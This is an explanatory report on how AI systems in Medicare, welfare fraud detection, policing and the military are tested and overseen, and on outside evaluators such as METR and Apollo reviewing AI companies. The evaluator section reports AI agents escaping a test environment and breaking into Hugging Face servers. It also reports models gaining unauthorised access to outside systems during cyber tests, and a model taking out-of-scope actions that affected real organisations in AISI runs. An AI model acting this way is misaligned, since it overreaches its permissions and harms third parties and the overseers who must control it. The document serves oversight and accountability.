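The delays are well established, because CMS documented many of them itself. The companies were supposed to answer within three days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that in early February CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Later that month it learned that Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters at all. One request waited 83 days, according to EFF. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, says the University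 of Washington's hospitals reported average waits of 15 to 20 days, compared with three days for standard requests before the pilot. Cantwell opposes the pilot and the hospitals dislike the paperwork, but CMS's own letters also document long delays.

The denials are harder to interpret. EFF found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the contractor for Washington, denied more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of prior-authorisation requests that year, though for a different set of services. Texas's denial rate was above that figure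 on first submission and below it after a physician's review. A high denial rate doesn't prove error either, because an accurate reviewer would refuse many requests if CMS is right that doctors overuse these services.

Individual cases point to errors. An Arizona doctor who wanted to inject a patient's neck told KFF Health News that the denial letter was about the middle of the back. A radiologist in Oklahoma had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. Doctors suspect that AI made up these details. The head of Oklahoma's contractor said he had not heard of any such hallucinations. A hurried person could also have made the same mistakes. Experiences vary by state. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* quotes the association's president calling updates in Texas encouraging. BBC Science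 Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes mixed results across the country and an 83-year-old whose back treatment was refused three times.

CMS responds to its critics in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A licensed clinician must review every denial. A company earns nothing from a denial that is overturned on appeal. It receives only one payment per patient for a given service and must cover the cost of every resubmission, so a hasty denial can lose it money. CMS says it also audits the decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot for poor accuracy.

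These safeguards may be weak. The reviewing clinician can stop wrong denials but works for a company that earns money from denials, and nobody has published how many wrong ones the clinicians stop. Low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. Appeals correct only the cases that someone pursues, and in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, only 11.5% of denials led to an appeal in 2024.

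No outsider appears to have measured the pilot's error rate. EFF asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias or hallucination. The records EFF lists as released so far include contracts, status reports and audit procedures but no such tests, though CMS is still producing documents, so tests may exist. A suitable test would not be hard to design. CMS could draw 400 denials and 400 approvals at random and have them reviewed by clinicians whom neither it nor the companies had chosen, without revealing the original decisions. This would give the error rate for each group to within about five percentage points. The clinicians might disagree about some cases, and it would be useful to know how often they did.

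Between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denials, and demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care. New Jersey's contractor took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Arizona's contractor said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress first. The finding concerned legal procedure, not accuracy. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The pilot was still running in early December and may last until 2031. A 2025 planning document considered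 extending it to cancer treatment and air ambulances, where a three-day wait could do far more harm, although CMS says it currently plans no changes to the list.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on past applications, and it used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. An employee then examined the applications it flagged. The city said in advance that it would decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for residents.

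Early tests showed ethnic bias, and the city adjusted the model to remove it. The city also consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who criticised the project sharply, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It then piloted the model on real applications. Biases appeared again, including one against women. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to help, and the city abandoned the project.

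Outsiders could examine the case because Amsterdam responded to a records request with several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* used this material in a joint investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center. They reached the same conclusion as the city, which makes that conclusion more credible.

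The pilot subjected some applicants to extra scrutiny because of a model that did not work well. A silent trial would have avoided that, but it would have shown less about how caseworkers responded to the model. Still, the pilot kept the harm small and produced a result that could lead the city to stop. Michigan's agency, by contrast, made tens of thousands of accusations before it carried out a comparable check.

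### How the gaps opened

Nobody appears to have set a limit on errors in Michigan or in New York's chatbot project. Amsterdam could recognise that its model had failed because it had the performance of its own caseworkers for comparison. The Medicare pilot had a public limit on waiting times, and the published waiting times later showed that companies had exceeded it. No accuracy results have been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the denials also fell short.

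Facial recognition is the clearest case of a technology being used beyond the conditions it was tested in. Police moved from searching with posed photographs to searching with security footage, and from treating a match as a lead to treating it as grounds for arrest. Better laboratory scores would help with the problem of footage, but not much with the problem of arrests based on a match.

Evolv's advertising claimed more than the evidence supported. Schools could also change the scanners' sensitivity after testing and get a very different mix of misses and false alarms. Contractors in the Medicare pilot were still adding features in the spring, so a January test of their software would already have been out of date. In Amsterdam, the model behaved differently in the live pilot than in early tests, which the city noticed because it measured bias again.

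### Why the cases give no failure rate

Investigators examine systems that people have complained about, so six cases chosen this way can't show what share of public-sector AI systems fail. They may overstate the problem, because a benefits system that makes few mistakes attracts little attention, or understate it, because failures go unreported when the victims never learn that software was involved.

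Working out what share of arrests based on matches were wrongful requires the total number of those arrests, which nobody has published. Suppose US police have made 12 wrongful arrests because of false matches. If matches led to 1,200 arrests in total, 1 in 100 was wrongful, and if they led to 120,000, 1 in 10,000 was. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, because an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never be counted.

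MiDAS is the exception, because the state reviewed a large set of the system's decisions and counted the wrong ones. The resulting error rate covers only that system's accusations in one period.

A few well-documented cases can still settle some questions. One missed knife disproves a claim that a system detects every weapon. The arrests show that officers sometimes fail to do simple checks, which no laboratory test of the software could have revealed. To follow up on these cases, a police force could take a random sample of its matches, including those that led nowhere, and record how often the match was the right person and what officers did to check.

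## Military AI: the dispute over reliability and the government audits of testing

Armed forces keep most of their test results secret, so a records request like the one in Amsterdam would probably not produce them. Outsiders learn about the reliability of US military AI largely from court records and from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors can question Pentagon officials on behalf of Congress.

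### Anthropic and the Department of War

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it.

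In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He also gave them until 27 February to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive refused, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that frontier systems (the most advanced general-purpose models) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but it had not taken up the offer. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about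 democratic values and outdated laws.

The department said it wanted permission for all lawful uses and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do with a product, which Hegseth called an attempt to seize "veto power". On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

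Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was arbitrary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case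 Next?*, still expected the court to agree.

The lawsuits are about free speech, procedure and the secretary's powers, so they are unlikely to settle whether Claude is reliable enough for any particular weapon.

### What "human involvement" means

The two sides' statements about weapons can both be true because they use different definitions. Amodei calls a weapon fully autonomous if it selects and attacks targets with no person in the loop. The department's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons in much the same way but doesn't ban them. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

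The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon. A commander can assess an area and decide to release the weapon, which then finds and attacks targets by itself. Such a weapon involves a human under the department's definition but is still fully autonomous under Amodei's. "All lawful uses" could therefore have included the use Anthropic wanted to exclude.

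As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons. Congress had not passed a law on how reliable the department's AI models must be.

### Whether anyone has published a failure rate

Amodei's statement gives no failure rate and describes no test. The district court's account of his emails to the department quotes no figures either. According to that account, Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, and on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

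The department has not published a figure either. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities, not its reliability. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, raised other worries in the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, that the model might contain hidden backdoors, and that its performance might "drift". The court found no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and noted that a deployed model doesn't change unless someone replaces it. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

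The department and Anthropic probably both have relevant evidence. The department and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the department approves it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with those of people and with earlier baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. It knows how the model behaved in its own tests but cannot directly see how the department uses it.

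Amodei's claim deserves some weight even without numbers. Sellers usually overstate what their products can do, and Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by saying that its product was not good enough. However, Anthropic also had another reason for refusing, telling the department that dropping the limits would contradict its values. The claim also covered competitors' models, which Anthropic knew less well than its own. Developers have released much more capable models since February, when the claim was made, so only new tests can show whether it is still true.

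### What a test would need

As with the triage system, the limits have to be set for a particular use. For example, a hypothetical drone might patrol a stretch of road in daylight and attack tanks without human approval. It could fail by attacking a civilian vehicle or its own side, ignoring a tank, or continuing after an order to stop.

Suppose the force plans 1,000 missions, and on each one the drone passes 50 civilian vehicles. If the government will tolerate five wrongful attacks in total, the drone may attack no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful attack, or 600 missions. But vehicles on the same mission share the same light, weather and camera. If the results within a mission have a correlation of only 0.1, its 50 vehicles count as about 8.5 independent ones, and the test needs roughly 3,500 missions.

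How many wrongful attacks to tolerate is a decision for a government, within the laws of war, so Anthropic could not have set the limit of five. But the department would have needed Anthropic's knowledge as well as its own to judge how the model fails, which is a good argument for the joint research that Amodei offered.

Testers could run much of this on recorded footage and in simulation, but they would have to show that the results carry over to real flights. They would also need people to play the enemy because an opposing army, unlike callers to a triage line, will try to make the system fail by painting its vehicles, building decoys and jamming signals. A failure rate measured without such an opponent could be far too low, and it would go out of date when the opponent's tactics changed.

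Amodei compared autonomous weapons with the judgement of trained troops, so a test could also use soldiers as a human benchmark by giving them the same footage and time to decide as the system.

Publishing every weakness would help an enemy, as Evolv argued about its scanners, but the department could still publish the number of trials and whether an independent office had accepted the result.

### The office that oversees weapons tests

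The Pentagon already has an office to oversee the tests that show whether new weapons work under realistic conditions before troops depend on them. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has done this for more than four decades, and it also oversees live-fire tests. It is independent of the programmes that develop the weapons, but the defence secretary can change its size.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that the law didn't require and cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal and efficient. By September 2025, the number of positions had risen to 45.

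GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the effects. The changes had streamlined some processes, but the staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they now covered more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

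The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024, after several years in which the number stayed between 237 and 266. Some of this drop is harmless, since programmes leave the list when they finish testing, merge or end. But the office's civilian positions fell by a larger proportion, so the number of programmes per position rose from about two to nearly four.

A larger gap concerns weapons that the Pentagon buys through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase this oversight. Its staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

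GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people is less likely to find such a case. The report also covers all kinds of weapons, so it doesn't show how the cuts affected AI specifically. The office closed two divisions, including one whose work included emerging technologies, while its new cyber and space units grew faster than most others.

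### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, looked at AI projects more directly. GAO judged them against six tenets for "responsible AI" that the department adopted in 2021, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. The tenets are in a memo rather than a binding instruction, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that people at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

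The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the armed services and defence agencies, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance and helps with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these answers:

- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said that theirs had not.
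- Four said that none of the project's requirements were aligned with the tenets.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Three did not know.

In the first answer, the six teams that had found risks may have been doing their job, since every system used in combat carries some risk. The four that had found none may be the greater concern. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which could also explain why an official didn't yet know about monitoring. The second answer is harder to excuse, because testers usually judge a system against its written requirements. If those leave out verification and monitoring, a project can meet all of them without anyone measuring how often the system fails in use.

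Ten projects can't represent the department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The officials were describing their own work, and GAO did not test any of the systems. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the department's push for speed in January 2026, so practice may have changed since.

GAO also found problems that affect more than the ten projects. A council meant to resolve questions about responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said working together could have helped with difficulties they had during that time. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice. The division responsible for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring had filled three of its ten positions, and officials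 thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

### New models within 30 days

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that the law does not set. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a presidential memorandum in June repeated the deadline. The memorandum called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it neither assigned an office to ensure this nor funded the work.

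Thirty days is long enough to test a language model on recorded cases but too short for most tests with people. The planted-error experiment suggested for the triage staff would take about five weeks, and live trials of a weapon would take much longer. Testers also have a growing workload, because on 1 May the department increased the number of frontier AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have to start an evaluation about every 11 days.

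The deadline would do little harm if it applied only to making a model available. The department could let staff draft memos with a new model after 30 days but bar its use in targeting until the tests for that use were complete. However, the strategy left the details of adoption to later guidance. Directive 3000.09 still governs autonomous weapons, but much of the software that supports targeting is not an autonomous weapon.

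Hegseth argues that the military should move quickly because delays also lead to deaths. In a January speech he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", and that committee cycles lasting months or years were unacceptable. In November 2025 he had said that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. This is a serious argument, because if a new tool would protect soldiers better than the old one, every month of testing leaves them with the worse protection.

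Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how likely the tool is to be bad. Suppose the current method causes ten serious errors a month, and a new AI tool would cause five if it works as hoped and 40 if it doesn't. Waiting a month for test results causes five extra errors if the tool is good and prevents 30 if it is bad. The test is worth the delay if the chance of a bad tool is greater than one in seven. An official who has no evidence about the failure rate can't know whether the chance is that high, and a short first test could be enough to find out.

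Testing can also speed adoption. In its 2022 plan, the department argued that responsible AI would overcome users' hesitancy. Kane and Chaudhry, who welcome the removal of old barriers, warn that operators will bypass systems they don't trust.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Kane and Chaudhry, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the military command for the region used Claude within Maven, a targeting platform run by Palantir. The software generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite a Pentagon total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, which doesn't show how many of the targets AI had proposed.

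On this account, Claude was suggesting targets to people, which Anthropic's terms allowed. The human review therefore matters a great deal, but few details of it have been published. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while 20 teams sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. Time pressure may also make reviewers more prone to automation bias.

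No public figures show how many of the proposed targets were wrong or how many the reviewers rejected. The number of rejections would not be enough on its own, because a rate of only two in 1,000 could mean either that the software was very accurate or that the reviewers would have approved almost any target. An exercise with planted false targets, like the test suggested for the triage staff, would distinguish between these explanations, provided the reviewers worked at the campaign's pace.

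## Outside reviews with access inside AI companies

GAO could question Pentagon officials about their AI projects because US law gives it that power. Outsiders who want to examine the companies that build the most advanced models have mostly needed those companies' permission. The companies gave more permission during 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

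### What each level of access can show

Anyone who can use a product can test it, as researchers did with legal research tools in 2024. These testers don't need anyone's approval to publish, and others can repeat their tests. But they see only the version on sale, and they can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter the vendor added.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testing from outside is not enough. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and change the model's internal activity and the numbers it learned in training. They use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the training data, the code, the documentation and the company's own test results.

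Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it has an ability that it doesn't normally show, and use the company's documents to decide where to look. Companies worry that this much access would leak their secrets, but Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep that risk low.

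The argument is strongest against claims that a model is safe. A failure is just as real when someone finds it from outside. A health service can also measure how often a triage system misses emergencies without seeing into the model, because the 3/*p* rule uses only outcomes. The service depends on the developer mainly to learn when the model changes.

Access to unreleased models lets evaluators find problems before customers do. Until recently, evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models covertly pursue unintended goals, considers this too late because a company may already have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and models may recognise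 that they are being tested.

Apollo's main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before any finished model existed, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Apollo is preparing to work inside AI companies and would benefit if others accepted its argument, but the timing of the incident supports that argument.

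Internal documents can reveal how sure a company is of its public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as large but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluation nonprofit METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two.

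Documents contain only what their writers knew and chose to include. Evaluators who can talk to staff and search the company's records can check whether the documents are complete. Even preparing for such a check can reveal problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic might not have found it then without METR's request. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

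### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this kind of review. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a leading developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, including models used only internally, because a sound model can still do harm in a badly run organisation.

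They grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the findings:

- AAL-1 (AI Assurance Level 1) matches the best outside assessments that existed in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and has them look at risks across the company.
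- AAL-3 goes further in both respects. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 lets auditors rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. AAL-4 is difficult because auditors would have to establish that the company had given them all the relevant records and that the model they tested was the one the company was running. Interviews cannot establish either point if the people interviewed are lying or don't know.

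An audit's findings can also go out of date within days, because companies adjust their models and the software around them, and users change how they use both. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, respond to new releases and serious incidents, and use automated checks for things that can change overnight. A finding about the triage system would lapse on the day the supplier installed a new version, even if no one had noticed a difference.

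The proposal's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who do this kind of work and would get more of it if companies adopted the scheme. The levels still help readers judge how much an "independent review" is worth, since the label alone could cover anything from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

### METR's reviews

The terms of access varied considerably across METR's reviews in 2026. METR received non-public material for its early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

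In one of these reviews, METR examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone, and that its own tests of the model helped to change its mind.

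The next project covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with it on which non-public details could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started running this way on a small scale but could not have made the operation hard to shut down.

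The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, reports produced on these terms will make the industry look safer than it is.

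Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that, because it needed the companies' goodwill, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This may be tolerable in an assessment of risks across the industry, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to compare them.

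A lighter review followed on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought less of the safeguards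 after seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

In November METR published a review based on much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

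Readers can't check how METR reached this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible because the evidence concerned how Anthropic improves its models. METR had the right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they could not know about the smaller redactions in the May report.

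The company also decided how much access to give. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed another part of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models existing on 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date, which is a good argument for the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose.

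### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them permanently, and committed Anthropic to doing so. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the start of the arrangement, under which METR gets employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. At the time, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see this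 material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing advanced models and says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and can publish without a company veto. This is a real change from the terms METR accepted for the October review. But the November assessment shows that an evaluator's evidence can still be redacted even when the company has no veto.

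Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better.

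Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for this. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk, so auditors have little to verify. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can develop standards from it. The redactions six weeks later instead withheld information from the public.

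This objection applies less to ordinary reliability. For decades, testers have had methods for checking specific claims such as "the system misses fewer than 4 emergencies in 10,000."

### Government testers

Government bodies also test models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, focuses on abilities and behaviour that could threaten security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency that tested facial recognition. In 2025, the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of evaluating national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has published evaluations of some models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

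In August 2026 AISI published a report on a test that went wrong. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connected, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The true rate under those conditions could be from about 10% to 36%.

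AISI published an unfavourable result about a leading model and disclosed a risky practice of its own, as one would hope from an independent tester. But the result has little to do with ordinary use, because Anthropic provides its general models to customers with the cyber safeguards switched on.

When the British and US governments set up their AI testing bodies, neither gave its testers the power to block a release. The British government said its institute was not a regulator, and the US Commerce Department told CAISI to work through voluntary agreements with developers. The testers' influence comes from publishing, from advising ministers and officials, and from developers' wish to fix problems before release.

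In October 2026, people were still arguing over how much power the US government should have to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the bill seemed to set an extremely high bar for the government to block development or deployment (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record.

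### Whether METR can check Anthropic

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, sharply criticizes embedded evaluation in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, citing concerns about its independence, staff and authority.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would cost a customer a great deal. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects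 that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisors away.

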